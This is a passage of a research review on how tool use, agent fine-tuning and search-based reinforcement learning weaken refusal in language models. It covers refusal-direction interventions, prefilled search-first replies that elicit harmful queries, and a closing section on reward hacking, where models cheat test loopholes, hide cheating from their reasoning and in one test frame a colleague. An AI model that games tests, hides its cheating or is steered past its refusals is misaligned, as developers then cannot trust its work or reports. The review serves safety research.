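The specifications produce the largest drop in every model. A chat prompt padded to the same length scored between 0.867 and 0.916, so length isn't the main reason. The last two rows separate the effect of format from that of meaning. Rewriting the specifications as plain text, with the same information about each tool, recovers much of the loss, but keeping the schema and replacing its words with pronounceable nonsense recovers little or nothing.

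These figures for Llama-3.1-8B are close to those of Rodríguez and colleagues, although one group emphasizes that harm is still readable and the other that it is less readable. Both groups got a higher AUC for this model with tools when they recomputed the direction from tool prompts (0.83 and 0.89). Some of the apparent loss is therefore a change in how the model represents harm, which a direction computed from chat prompts partly misses.

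Pan and colleagues next measured the average change in the model's activations when the same tool specification appears as a schema instead of plain text. For harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, this change points away from the refusal direction at every layer. Counteracting the change at moderate strength raised the refusal rate from 5% to 47.5% and cut harmful tool calls from 95% to 45%. Doubling the strength made 77.5% of the outputs invalid. The result at moderate strength is good evidence that the change affects refusal in this model, but Pan and colleagues compared it with no intervention, not with an equally strong push in a random direction.

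They also tested the format without editing the activations. A model first judged whether carrying out a request would be unsafe, and could use its tools only if it answered no. The judging step showed the schema in one version and plain text in the other. On AgentHarm, plain text raised the refusal rate from 6% to 72% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 37% to 73% for Qwen3-8B. It raised the rate by only nine points for Gemini 3.1 Flash and lowered it by nine points for GPT-5.4-mini. The format therefore has a large effect on refusal in the two small open models but may have little effect in stronger ones.

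### Restoring the signal

Gupta and colleagues found that the average refusal score was lower for the tool versions of their requests than for the chat versions in four of their five models. In all five, a lower score predicted an unsafe call, with an AUC between 0.76 and 0.86. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen run with an unsafe call has a lower refusal score than a randomly chosen run without one.

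If the lower score causes the unsafe calls, restoring it should prevent them. Gupta and colleagues patched each tool run so that its score at one layer matched the score for the corresponding chat prompt. They also removed the direction altogether in chat to test how this affected refusals.

| Model | Score fell with tools | AUC | Unsafe calls that patching prevented (%) | Prevented because the model made no call (%) | Chat refusals before and after removal (%) |
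|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Yes | 0.81 | 24 | 15 | 78, then 94 |
| Mistral-7B | Yes | 0.76 | 20 | 13 | 49, then 33 |
| Command R7B | Yes | 0.77 | 34 | 29 | 68, then 33 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Yes | 0.79 | 90 | 87 | 66, then 100 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | No | 0.86 | 13 | 9 | 71, then 59 |

In four models, between 66% and 87% of the unsafe calls remained. Gemma is the exception, but it made unsafe calls on only 13% of prompts to begin with. Llama's score predicts unsafe calls better than any other model's, although tools didn't lower it, so a good predictor isn't necessarily the reason that refusal falls. Gupta and colleagues don't compare the drop in scores with shifts along random directions, so the drop may partly reflect the general movement of activations that Rodríguez and colleagues found.

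When the intervention prevented a call, the model usually called no tool at all. That is the right outcome for a harmful request, but the intervention didn't make models choose safer actions. Of the calls they still made, 80% to 96% were unsafe.

Steering, which means adding the direction at increasing strengths, can reduce harmless tool use along with unsafe calls. In Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-70B, the strength that eliminated nearly all unsafe calls also eliminated 87% to 90% of calls on harmless requests. In Qwen3-14B, the strongest steering that left the output coherent cut the unsafe rate from 54% to 24% and harmless tool use from 66% to 48%. Weaker steering sometimes worked better. In Mistral-7B, it reduced unsafe calls from 27% to 17% without reducing harmless ones.

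A separate tendency to call tools may explain why restoring refusal isn't enough. Gong and colleagues found that the standard agent prompt gave Qwen3-8B an 85% average probability of starting with a tool call when the user's request was neutral. Words such as "discuss" in the request cut that to under 1%. In their account, the prompt makes calling a tool the default, which the request either suppresses or leaves alone. A refusal might have to overcome the same default, but they used only harmless tasks and didn't test this.

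### What the request asks the model to do

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, studied whether a model calls a tool at all, before it has seen what the tool returns. They call this narrower decision tool admission. In their tests, the user supplies a web address and asks for something harmful based on the page. The model's only tool fetches that page, so the call itself does no harm. But across seven open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, an average of 74.5% of the answers that followed such a call were harmful.

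To find out what the decision depends on, they split 147 requests into three parts: a topic, such as a controlled substance; an operation, such as explaining how to produce it; and a modifier, such as "step by step". They wrote eight versions of each request, covering every combination of parts kept and parts neutralized or removed. In this factorial experiment, the effect of the operation is the average difference between keeping it and neutralizing or removing it, across the four combinations of the other two parts.

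Keeping the harmful operation lowered the rate of tool calls by 19 percentage points on average, compared with 8 for the topic and 7 for the modifier. But these effects interacted strongly. A harmful topic lowered the rate by only 1.5 points, from 86.3% to 84.8%, when the operation was neutral and there was no modifier, but by about 22 points when the harmful operation and the modifier were both present. The models mostly responded to the combination, which is sensible, since describing a controlled substance is usually harmless, unlike explaining how to make it.

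The operation effect ranged from 3 to 40 points in six of the open models. Mistral-7B, which seldom called the tool, showed the opposite effect. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed larger effects, between 23 and 51 points. Neutralizing the operation changes a request's wording as well as its meaning, so Nawal and colleagues don't claim to have isolated the effect of harmful intent.

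They also computed a direction from the difference between requests with the harmful operation and requests with a neutral one, then removed it while the model handled new requests. Tool calls rose by 2.0 to 9.5 points in four models, and the other three showed no clear change. When they tested the direction on the same requests they had used to compute it, the rise was between 13 and 51 points in five models. Intervention results that haven't been checked on new prompts may therefore overstate the effect.

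In the final test, Nawal and colleagues computed a text-refusal direction with no tool present, then pushed the models along it as they decided whether to call a tool. Compared with a push in a random direction, this cut harmful calls by 71 points in Mistral-Nemo-12B, 33 in Hermes-3-8B and 6 in Llama-3.1-8B, but raised them by 12 in Qwen2.5-7B. The test couldn't show much in the other three models, because either the random push had too large an effect or the model hardly called the tool anyway. Refusing in words and withholding a call therefore share some internal mechanisms in certain models, but pushing a model towards text refusal can also make harmful calls more frequent.

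### How strong is the causal case?

The evidence that information about harm survives is strong, because different groups found it with different prompts and models. It is less clear that the models use this information, since being able to read harm from an activation doesn't establish that the model's decision depends on it. A direction in the activations can pick up any difference between harmful and harmless prompts, including their vocabulary. Nawal and colleagues found that a simple classifier using only the text of a request flagged harmful calls about as well as one using activations.

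Interventions can establish that, but their results conflict. Removing the refusal direction made Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 27B refuse more in chat, the opposite of what the original theory predicts. One likely reason is how Gupta and colleagues chose the direction. They took the layer where average activations on harmful and harmless prompts were furthest apart, whereas Arditi and colleagues tried many candidates and kept the one that best controlled refusal while leaving other behaviour alone. When Gupta and colleagues ran the original test for side effects on harmless prompts, only Command R7B's direction passed, and those for Qwen and Gemma failed by a wide margin. Removing Command R7B's direction halved its refusals, as the theory predicts.

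A poor choice of direction probably isn't the whole explanation. Removing a random direction hardly changed refusal in either model, and Qwen's answers stayed coherent. When Qwen had tools, removing the chosen direction also lowered its unsafe calls from 46% to 23.5%, although the theory predicts an increase. That direction may contribute to both compliance and refusal in Qwen. The claim that tools make models less likely to refuse when they detect harm therefore fits the behaviour better than the claim that models with tools can't detect it. However, no single direction explains how detecting harm leads to refusal in every model.

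These results also don't show where the effect comes from. Rodríguez and colleagues note that it could arise in pretraining, instruction tuning, safety training or training in tool use. Pan and colleagues suggest that tool-use training pairs tool schemas with action so often that the format becomes a cue to act. If they are right, some loss of refusal is a side effect of teaching a model to use tools, and researchers should see it when they test the same model before and after agent training.

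## Does fine-tuning on harmless agent tasks lower refusal?

Fine-tuning on harmless agent tasks often lowers refusal, at least in small models. When Hahm and colleagues fine-tuned five instruction-tuned models on harmless web or coding tasks, harmful completions rose in all eight comparisons and refusal fell in six. But the two changes don't always occur together. One model almost stopped refusing but got no better at the harmful tasks it attempted. Another refused more often than before and still completed four times as many harmful tasks.

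*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) had earlier reported a similar loss in chat models. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo and tested them on 330 harmful instructions. After training on ten deliberately harmful examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered nearly any such instruction. Fine-tuning on ordinary datasets that teach models to answer questions helpfully rather than to act as agents, such as Alpaca and Dolly, also weakened safety, though less.

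### Five models before and after

Hahm and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of each of three open models (Llama-3.1-8B, GLM-4-9B and Qwen2.5-7B), one on recorded web-navigation tasks and the other on coding tasks. They fine-tuned two closed models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on the coding tasks only. Neither training set contained harmful requests.

The team then ran one ability test and one safety test on each version. For web agents, the ability test was WebArena-Lite, which has 165 tasks on realistic websites such as a shop and a forum. The safety test was WebDojo, which the team built. The results cover 63 of its 70 harmful tasks. These take place on seven mock websites and need at most four steps each. Examples include buying cocaine from an online shop and uploading a file of sensitive medical information.

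In the ability test for coding agents, the agent wrote code to complete 124 tasks in a simulated household, such as cooling a lettuce and putting it on the countertop. The safety test, RedCode-Exec, had 2,085 requests to write and run risky code in a sealed environment, such as code that deletes the file holding a computer's user accounts.

The table shows percentages before and after fine-tuning.

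| Training | Model | Harmless tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | Llama-3.1-8B | 2.4 → 22.4 | 23.8 → 61.9 | 31.8 → 7.9 |
| Web | GLM-4-9B | 5.5 → 17.0 | 27.0 → 54.0 | 3.2 → 4.8 |
| Web | Qwen2.5-7B | 3.0 → 7.3 | 14.3 → 57.1 | 3.2 → 12.7 |
| Code | Llama-3.1-8B | 71.8 → 71.8 | 43.4 → 66.1 | 15.2 → 2.6 |
| Code | GLM-4-9B | 22.6 → 72.6 | 63.3 → 72.4 | 13.7 → 1.5 |
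| Code | Qwen2.5-7B | 70.2 → 85.5 | 58.3 → 86.0 | 6.0 → 3.1 |
| Code | GPT-4o-mini | 41.1 → 70.2 | 30.1 → 42.0 | 40.1 → 37.0 |
| Code | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50.8 → 83.9 | 50.2 → 77.8 | 19.9 → 3.2 |

After fine-tuning on harmless agent tasks, Llama's refusal rate on web tasks fell by three quarters, and Gemini's on coding tasks fell by more than four fifths. But GLM and Qwen refused more web tasks after training, although GLM's increase was a single task. Hahm and colleagues therefore overstate their results when they describe the loss of refusal as consistent across models and domains.

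### Separating lost refusal from gained competence

Qwen's web results are the clearest case of a model becoming more dangerous without refusing less, because after training it could complete many harmful tasks it had previously failed. Before training, it refused 2 of the 63 harmful tasks, completed 9, and did neither on 52 (82.5%). Afterwards, it refused 8, completed 36, and did neither on 19 (30.2%).

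The harmful completion rate is *c = (1 − r) × q*, where *r* is the refusal rate and *q* is the share of unrefused tasks that the agent completed. This formula separates the effect of refusal from the effect of competence. For Qwen, *q* rose from 9 in 61 (15%) to 36 in 55 (65%). If its refusal rate had stayed at 3.2%, the harmful completion rate would have reached 63.4% instead of 57.1%. The additional refusals therefore lowered the rate by about 6 percentage points, far less than the increase in competence raised it.

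The table below applies the same arithmetic to the other models. Its two middle columns show what the harmful completion rate would have been if only the refusal rate had changed, and if only *q* had changed.

| Training | Model | Before (%) | Only refusal changes (%) | Only *q* changes (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | Llama-3.1-8B | 23.8 | 32.1 | 45.9 | 61.9 |
| Web | GLM-4-9B | 27.0 | 26.5 | 54.9 | 54.0 |
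| Web | Qwen2.5-7B | 14.3 | 12.9 | 63.4 | 57.1 |
| Code | Llama-3.1-8B | 43.4 | 49.8 | 57.5 | 66.1 |
| Code | GLM-4-9B | 63.3 | 72.3 | 63.4 | 72.4 |
| Code | Qwen2.5-7B | 58.3 | 60.1 | 83.4 | 86.0 |
| Code | GPT-4o-mini | 30.1 | 31.6 | 39.9 | 42.0 |
| Code | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50.2 | 60.7 | 64.4 | 77.8 |

In seven of the eight cases, the change in *q* matters more than the change in refusal. This includes Llama on web tasks, whose refusal fell more than any other model's. The exception is GLM on coding tasks, where the drop in refusal accounts for essentially all of the increase.

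*q* depends on caution as well as skill. GLM's score on the household tasks more than tripled after coding training, but its *q* on risky code stayed at 73%. Llama's *q* rose from 51% to 68% although its household score didn't change. An agent that runs a safer version of a dangerous script has neither refused nor caused the harm, so its *q* rises if training makes it less careful. Some of the apparent competence in the table may therefore be lost caution. The calculation also assumes that the tasks a model used to refuse are about as hard as the rest.

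GPT-4o-mini and Gemini were trained on the same coding data, and both improved by around 30 percentage points on the household tasks. Gemini lost most of its refusal, while GPT-4o-mini lost only three points and still refused more than a third of the harmful tasks. A model can evidently learn this kind of work without losing much refusal. The results don't explain why the two models differ. Both are closed, so the training presumably ran on the companies' own services, which may work differently. When Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's service in 2023, the only training setting they could control was the number of passes through the data.

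### How reliable are the figures?

The web test is small, and GLM and Qwen each refused only two tasks before training, so refusals could hardly fall. The standard prompt tells the agent to "try your best not to reject user's demand", which probably helps explain those low counts. It can't explain the change by itself, because it is the same before and after training. WebDojo also detects refusals by looking for phrases such as "I can't", so an untrained model that declined in other words, or gave a muddled answer, would count as having neither refused nor completed the task. Qwen's apparent gain of six refusals could therefore partly reflect a change in wording, or be due to chance. It doesn't seem to reflect indiscriminate caution, because in a separate run the trained Qwen agent refused none of WebDojo's harmless tasks.

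RedCode-Exec is much larger, but it isn't always clear that its tasks deserve a refusal. For example, one coding request that Hahm and colleagues present as harmful is for a script that copies the system's list of software sources to another folder, which an administrator might reasonably want. The household tasks are too different from these requests to show whether a model was refusing legitimate system work before training, so some of the drop in refusals could be a drop in over-refusal.

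The paper also reports inconsistent figures for the same agent. In the main results, the trained Llama web agent completes 61.9% of harmful tasks and refuses 7.9%. In the experiment that introduces the team's remedy, a short text that starts the agent's reply, the same agent without the remedy completes 76.2% and refuses none. A third set of results gives 63.3% and 6.1%, which match fractions of 49 tasks instead of 63, so a smaller sample may explain them. The second set fits 63 tasks, which means nine more completions and five fewer refusals than in the main results. Hahm and colleagues don't explain this difference, although they chose settings to make the evaluation reproducible. Refusal falls far below the original 31.8% in all three sets, so the finding for Llama holds, but the unexplained variation is about as large as Qwen's gain.

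### Newer and larger agents

Hahm and colleagues published the final version of their study in the proceedings of the AI conference AAAI in March 2026, but all five of its models date from 2024. The three open models have only 7 to 9 billion parameters. The study used only one training set for each kind of work, and neither set includes safety examples. A developer that mixes in such examples, as Alibaba did for Qwen3-Coder-Next, might get a different result.

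Fine-tuning a newer model on harmless tasks barely changed how often it avoided harm. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on successful recordings of ordinary desktop work. Its success rate on OSWorld, which tests such work, rose from 41.8% to 49.0%. On OS-BLIND, where a harmless-looking instruction leads to harm in its particular setting, the share of tasks in which the agent avoided the harm rose from 5.0% to 6.7%. This is weak evidence that refusal survives training, because the agent was already causing the harm in 95% of tasks before fine-tuning and could hardly have got worse. The measure also counts accidental failures as avoidance, as Kang and colleagues point out.

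*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (Dixit, 2026) tested a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, for misconduct rather than refusal. Dixit fine-tuned the model on one set of about 1,000 tool-use examples at a time and tested it in a simulated scenario where it could leak confidential information on its own initiative. The model leaked in 4.6% of runs before training and 7.3% after training on ToolACE, a public set of tool-use examples. The rate was 11.0% after training on harmless task records written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 15.5% after training on records of the same tasks written by Gemini 2.5 Flash.

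Dixit also had Gemini write records that included harmful actions, such as interfering with another program, and then remove those actions. Training on the cleaned records led to leaks in 24.6% of runs, about the same as training on the originals (24.9%). So data with no harmful actions can still make a model behave worse, depending on how the data was produced. But none of the models, trained or untrained, schemed in a separate set of tests, and harmless data didn't increase blackmail. The leaking result also comes from a single prompt, which the model answered 1,000 times.

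*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) provides the best evidence that safety can survive further agent training. The experiments used four open models (7 to 14 billion parameters) and ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks with simulated tools. Most of the requests are legitimate but carry a hidden risk. For example, a user might ask the agent to free up disk space, and the agent has to avoid deleting important files. Another model gives each run separate scores for safety and helpfulness, each from 0 to 3.

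Plaut expected helpfulness training to damage safety, but found that the models were already unsafe on these tasks and had little to lose. The experiment therefore began by training them for safety, using pairs of better and worse runs, and then trained them for helpfulness in the same way. Let *S* be the safety score after safety training alone, *H* the safety score after helpfulness training alone, and *B* the safety score after both in that order. The share of the safety gain that persisted is then

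*P = (B − H) / (S − H)*

For example, 84% of the gain would have persisted if the scores were 2.0 for *S*, 1.0 for *H* and 1.84 for *B*. The average in the experiments was also 84%, with individual results between 64% and 105%.

This result doesn't contradict Hahm and colleagues, because the two studies used different training methods and measured different behaviours. Refusing is seldom the right response in ToolEmu, and it may be the most dangerous one when the request is to send firefighters to a burning building. The two stages of training also drew on the same pool of tasks, whereas teaching a chat model to browse adds an unfamiliar kind of work. Plaut acknowledges that the helpfulness training may have been ineffective. In the reverse experiment, safety training erased nearly all of the earlier gain in helpfulness, which gives some reason to suspect this.

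### Cybersecurity and other specialisms

Cybersecurity training seems to produce far larger losses, but the best-known experiment didn't use harmless data. In *CyberLLMInstruct*, ElZemity, Arief and Li (2025) fine-tuned seven models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters on 54,928 pairs of instructions and responses. The models got better at answering cybersecurity questions, but their safety scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell in every category. Llama 3.1 8B's score for resisting prompt injection dropped from 0.95 to 0.15, and Llama 2 70B's dropped from 0.85 to 0.20.

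The training data deliberately included phishing material, malware and evasion techniques, and ElZemity and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of this material from that of the benign examples. Their tests used disguised and manipulative prompts to look for problems as varied as misinformation and excessive output. The results show that a larger model isn't necessarily protected, but not how often any of the seven models would refuse a plain request for malware.

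For law and finance, the available evidence compares different models. *TRIDENT* (2025) found that several models specialized in these fields gave the most harmful answers of all the models it tested. Legal models often treated an unethical request as a client's question and suggested a workaround. Professional training could plausibly weaken refusal in this way, but without a test of each model's parent, we can't know how often the model would have refused before that training.

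Tests before and after training on harmless non-agent data have mostly matched Qi and colleagues' findings. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports more harmful compliance from Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B after training on school mathematics, on sentiment classification, and on code. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found that mathematics training weakened safety in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, though less than harmful data did. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) found that one pass through the Dolly dataset also made larger models, Qwen2.5 14B and 32B, more harmful.

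The main exception is a broader experiment by Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*. They trained four small models on five harmless datasets, using four training configurations for each combination of model and dataset, and tested them on 1,840 harmful questions after each of five passes through the data. Harmful answers generally became more common during the first two passes, then less common. By the end, both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as before training, Qwen3-4B was safer, and only Llama-3.2-1B was less safe on average.

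Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found that some apparent losses of safety were measurement errors. Models trained on multiple-choice or yes/no questions sometimes answered harmful requests with a single letter or word. Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, labelled many of these meaningless answers unsafe, so the Qwen models' harmfulness scores swung widely on those two datasets. Agent training also teaches a model a narrow output format, so a similar error could affect agent studies that score only the text. Hahm and colleagues' results are less vulnerable to this error because, on the web tasks, they checked whether the website had changed.

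The number of passes may matter more for Hahm and colleagues' results. They trained for a single pass, which falls within the period when harmful answers were increasing in Vishnubhotla and colleagues' experiment. Longer training might restore some of an agent's refusal or remove what is left, and Hahm and colleagues report no results that would show which.

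## What does reinforcement learning with tools do to refusal?

Reinforcement learning lets a model try things and rewards the results, instead of giving it examples to imitate as supervised fine-tuning does. Most of the evidence on how this affects refusal comes from search agents. In the main experiment, the trained models' written refusals of harmful requests were about as firm as before training. But when a search came before the refusal, they wrote more harmful queries than the models they started from. The difference is probably smaller than the published headline figures, and in another experiment one common training algorithm made a search agent safer.

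### How a search agent learns

Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, set out a recipe that later studies of refusal follow closely. The model receives a question, reasons in writing, and puts a query between two markers if it needs information. The software runs the search and adds the results to the model's input. The model then reasons again, and either searches again or gives a final answer. A program compares this answer with the correct one and gives the run a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Training maximizes

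*J = E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)*

Here *x* is a question, *y* is the whole run, *r* is the reward, and *E* is the average over training questions and runs. *π* is the model being trained, and *π₀* is a fixed copy of it from the start of this training. The KL divergence measures how far the probabilities that *π* gives to its outputs have moved from those of *π₀*, and *β* sets how heavily the objective penalizes that change.

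This penalty applies only to the training questions, which are harmless, so the model can stay close to *π₀* on those and still change how it responds to harmful requests, which *π₀* refuses. The penalty can also be very weak. In the main experiment on refusal, *β* was 0.001, so the penalty for a divergence of 10 would be 1% of the reward for a correct answer.

Two algorithms are common. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a second model to predict the reward, reinforces tokens that led to better results than predicted, and limits how much one update can change the model. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several runs for the same question and compares each run's reward with the group's average. If two of five runs are correct, the average is 0.4, and GRPO reinforces everything the model wrote in those two runs, including the queries.

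A model trained this way never gets a reward for declining to answer, which helps explain why Search-R1 almost never reports that it can't find an answer. *Search Engines Never Say No* found that even when the search tool reported finding nothing, Search-R1 searched more and then usually gave a wrong answer. In 72% of those wrong runs, its reasoning described a finding that the model had never received.

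### When the search comes before the refusal

Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, tested whether this training affects responses to harmful requests, which they drew from four public collections. They trained instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion, using only ordinary factual questions. A judge model scored how firmly each response refused, how harmless the whole response was, and how harmless each search query was. The results are average scores, not refusal rates, on a scale from 0 to 100 where higher is safer.

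In the ordinary condition, the model received only the request. In the search-first condition, either the user told the model to search first, or the researchers wrote the first words of its reply so that a search came before any refusal. The table gives scores for the two smallest models, which could search a copy of Wikipedia. The ranges cover four versions of the search-first condition.

| Model | Measure | Original, ordinary | Trained, ordinary | Trained, search first |
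|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Refusal | 91.8 | 92.5 | 71.5–79.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Answer safety | 92.5 | 89.5 | 64.9–78.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Query safety | not given | 72.3 | 22.7–38.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Refusal | 96.2 | 97.1 | 74.0–89.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Answer safety | 96.9 | 96.2 | 70.9–88.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Query safety | not given | 41.3 | 12.6–26.2 |

Training barely changed verbal refusal in the ordinary condition. The trained Qwen model often refused and then searched for something harmless, such as the legal consequences of money laundering when the request was about how to launder money. When the search came first, its queries stayed much closer to the request. It also kept searching. In one example, the original model stopped after one safe search, while the trained model made three harmful searches, each about a different step of the crime.

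An agreeable opening without a search had much less effect, leaving Qwen's query safety at 60 or above. So the early search matters more than getting the model past the point where it would usually refuse.

Even when nothing pushed it to search first, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 94.5 for refusal but only 22.8 for query safety after GRPO training. Anyone who read only its replies would think it very safe. Nawal and colleagues found a similar split in models without this training, which wrote a refusal alongside 33.6% of their harmful tool calls.

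### How much of the drop comes from training?

The abstract says that search safety fell by up to 68.6% in Qwen and Llama models relative to their instruction-tuned originals, but the detailed results don't support that description. The 68.6% is Qwen's fall from 72.3 to 22.7, which compares the trained model in the ordinary condition with the same model in the search-first condition. It therefore measures the effect of searching first, not of training.

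The original models also write harmful queries when a search comes first, though training does seem to make the queries worse. In other parts of the study, the original Qwen model scored about 36 or 37 for query safety in this condition, and the original Llama model scored between 22 and 28. The trained Qwen model scored roughly 7 to 14 points lower than the original in three of the four versions and slightly higher in the fourth. This comparison is rough because the scores may come from different sets of requests and different versions of the condition. Yang and colleagues also plot direct comparisons, in which the trained models score below their originals for all sizes and both algorithms.

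The figures have also changed between versions. An abstract for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, also titled *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, reports that query safety fell by up to 82.4% and that the decline appeared within 50 training steps. Each of the 16 training configurations was run only once, though the direction of the result was the same in all of them.

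### Why accurate searching conflicts with refusal

Yang and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning and refusal training reward opposite habits. Reinforcement learning favours queries that closely repeat a factual question, because they are likely to find the answer. Refusal training teaches the model to move away from a harmful request by declining or changing the subject to something safe. Their reward scheme further encouraged direct queries by giving partial credit for a wrong answer if the search results contained the right one.

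The training contains no harmful requests, so the conflict depends on generalization. The model learns to repeat harmless questions in its queries and then does the same with harmful ones. Consistent with this account, the similarity between request and query in the search-first condition rose from 0.62 to 0.86 for Qwen, on a scale where 1 means nearly the same meaning. Over 200 steps of GRPO training, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen and the Llama model got better at answering factual questions while their search-first queries became more harmful.

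The team also looked for a matching change inside the models, using the difference-in-means method to compute a harmful direction at the point where a query begins. By step 200, the trained models' activations lay about 2.5 times as far towards the harmful side as the original models' activations.

Pushing the original Qwen model towards the safe side of the direction raised its query safety from 36.1 to 64.5, which is good evidence that the direction affects queries. This direction was also nearly at right angles to Qwen's refusal direction. Pushing along the refusal direction raised the score slightly more, to 66.5, but did so by putting refusal text into the search box. A model's choice of searches and its refusals therefore seem to depend on partly separate mechanisms, which would explain how training can change one and leave the other nearly unchanged.

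### A penalty for harmful searches

If training pushes activations towards the harmful side, subtracting something from the reward when this happens might prevent it. Yang and colleagues changed the reward to

*r = r₀ − λ × max(0, h · d)*

where *r₀* is the ordinary reward, *h* is the activation at the point where the query begins, *d* is the harmful direction, and *λ* is the strength of the penalty. Both *h* and *d* have length 1. A frozen copy of the original model computes *h*, so the model being trained can't lower the penalty just by changing how it represents harm. Activations on the safe side cost nothing.

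The method needs no harmful examples during training because some harmless questions fall slightly on the harmful side. About 10% of Qwen's training queries did, with an average projection of roughly 0.04. At the chosen strength of 16, a query with that projection incurs a penalty of 0.64, almost two thirds of the reward for a correct answer. After 50 steps, fewer than 1% of Qwen's queries incurred any penalty.

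The penalty returned query safety to the original models' level with little loss of accuracy on factual questions, and it added only 0.3% to the computation in each step. But the original level was low. In the search-first condition, the Qwen model scored 39.7 for query safety with the penalty, against 37.0 for the original, and the Llama model scored 24.8 against 22.5. The penalty prevents most of the damage from this training, but neither model is safe to use when a search comes first.

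The control experiment is also weaker than it looks. To check that the particular direction mattered, the researchers replaced it with a random one, and safety didn't recover. However, every activation fell on the unpenalized side of the random direction, so the experiment shows only that training without a penalty doesn't help, which was already known. A better control would have penalized the model equally often for something unrelated to harm. The results also don't show how the repaired models would respond to someone deliberately trying to get around the penalty.

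### PPO or GRPO?

GRPO made queries more harmful than PPO did in this experiment, possibly because GRPO gives the same credit to every token in a successful run. *SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite ranking when Qwen2.5-7B was trained to search. It used plain harmful requests with no search-first condition and measured the share of answers that were harmful. The table shows results on two collections of such requests, StrongREJECT and RRB, and on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge.

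| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Harmful answers, StrongREJECT (%) | Harmful answers, RRB (%) | Correct answers, TriviaQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 14.3 | 16.2 | 39.2 |
| Search, no further training | 27.3 | 29.1 | 45.5 |
| PPO on factual questions | 36.3 | 32.4 | 54.9 |
| GRPO on factual questions | 20.0 | 23.0 | 54.7 |
| PPO with safety tasks added | 0.2 | 2.2 | 54.9 |
| GRPO with safety tasks added | 0.5 | 1.0 | 53.7 |

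Giving the model a search tool did more harm than PPO training on either collection. PPO then added to the harm, while GRPO reversed part of it. The drift penalty may explain why the two studies disagree about GRPO. Zhan and colleagues found GRPO unstable, raised *β* to 0.05 (50 times the value in the other study), and added another term to steady the training. A model that can't move far from its starting point has less opportunity to lose its refusals. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, so it is too early to call either algorithm safer.

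The same study gives some reason to doubt that harmful queries have much effect on the final answer. Blocking those queries in the PPO-trained agent lowered its harmful answers on StrongREJECT only from 36.3% to 31.1%. Harmful answers were more common when the agent had made a harmful query, but much of that correlation may arise because a model that is more likely to search for something harmful is also more likely to write about it.

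Reinforcement learning for reasoning may be less of a problem. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) reports that training with automatically checkable rewards improved reasoning without weakening safety. This fits the idea that the problem with search comes from what the reward encourages rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

### When the model cheats

Training can also teach a model behavior its developers did not intend. In what researchers call reward hacking, the model finds a way to earn the reward without doing the task. For example, a coding model might make the tests report success without solving the problem. Anthropic researchers (MacDiarmid and colleagues) reported in November 2025 that models which learned such tricks in the company's own training environments later misbehaved in unrelated tests.

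Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, tried to reproduce this at the UK AI Security Institute. They used four open models (Olmo 3 with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and gpt-oss with 20 and 120 billion) and programming problems whose tests had three deliberate loopholes. In one version, the prompt included a description of the loopholes and an instruction not to use them. In another, the models first trained on about 70,000 artificial documents describing the loopholes, and the prompt did not mention the loopholes.

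All four models learned to cheat in most runs of the first version, despite the instruction. In the second, both Olmo models learned to cheat, but neither gpt-oss model did. Misbehaviour beyond cheating was much less consistent. In the second version, the Olmo models that cheated had average misalignment scores between 5.7% and 12.8% across several tests. Most of the increase came from one test of whether the model would frame a colleague, where the rate reached 65% in one run. The 7-billion-parameter model also misbehaved slightly more after the same training with the loopholes closed, so cheating may not account for all of its score.

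One proposed remedy is to tell the model during training that using the loopholes is acceptable, so that it doesn't learn to associate them with wrongdoing. Golechha and colleagues found less clear benefits from this than the Anthropic team had reported, and their highest rates on two of the tests occurred with such prompts. A stronger drift penalty made the model learn the loopholes more slowly, but in a comparison of two runs it also made the model more likely to cheat without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

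These results bear on refusal only indirectly, since a model that frames a colleague is acting on its own initiative. Cheating and harmful searching also need different fixes. Developers can remove the reward for cheating by closing loopholes in the tests, but a search agent that writes accurate queries is already doing what the reward is meant to encourage, so its developer has to reward something else as well.

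### Training for safety and tool use together

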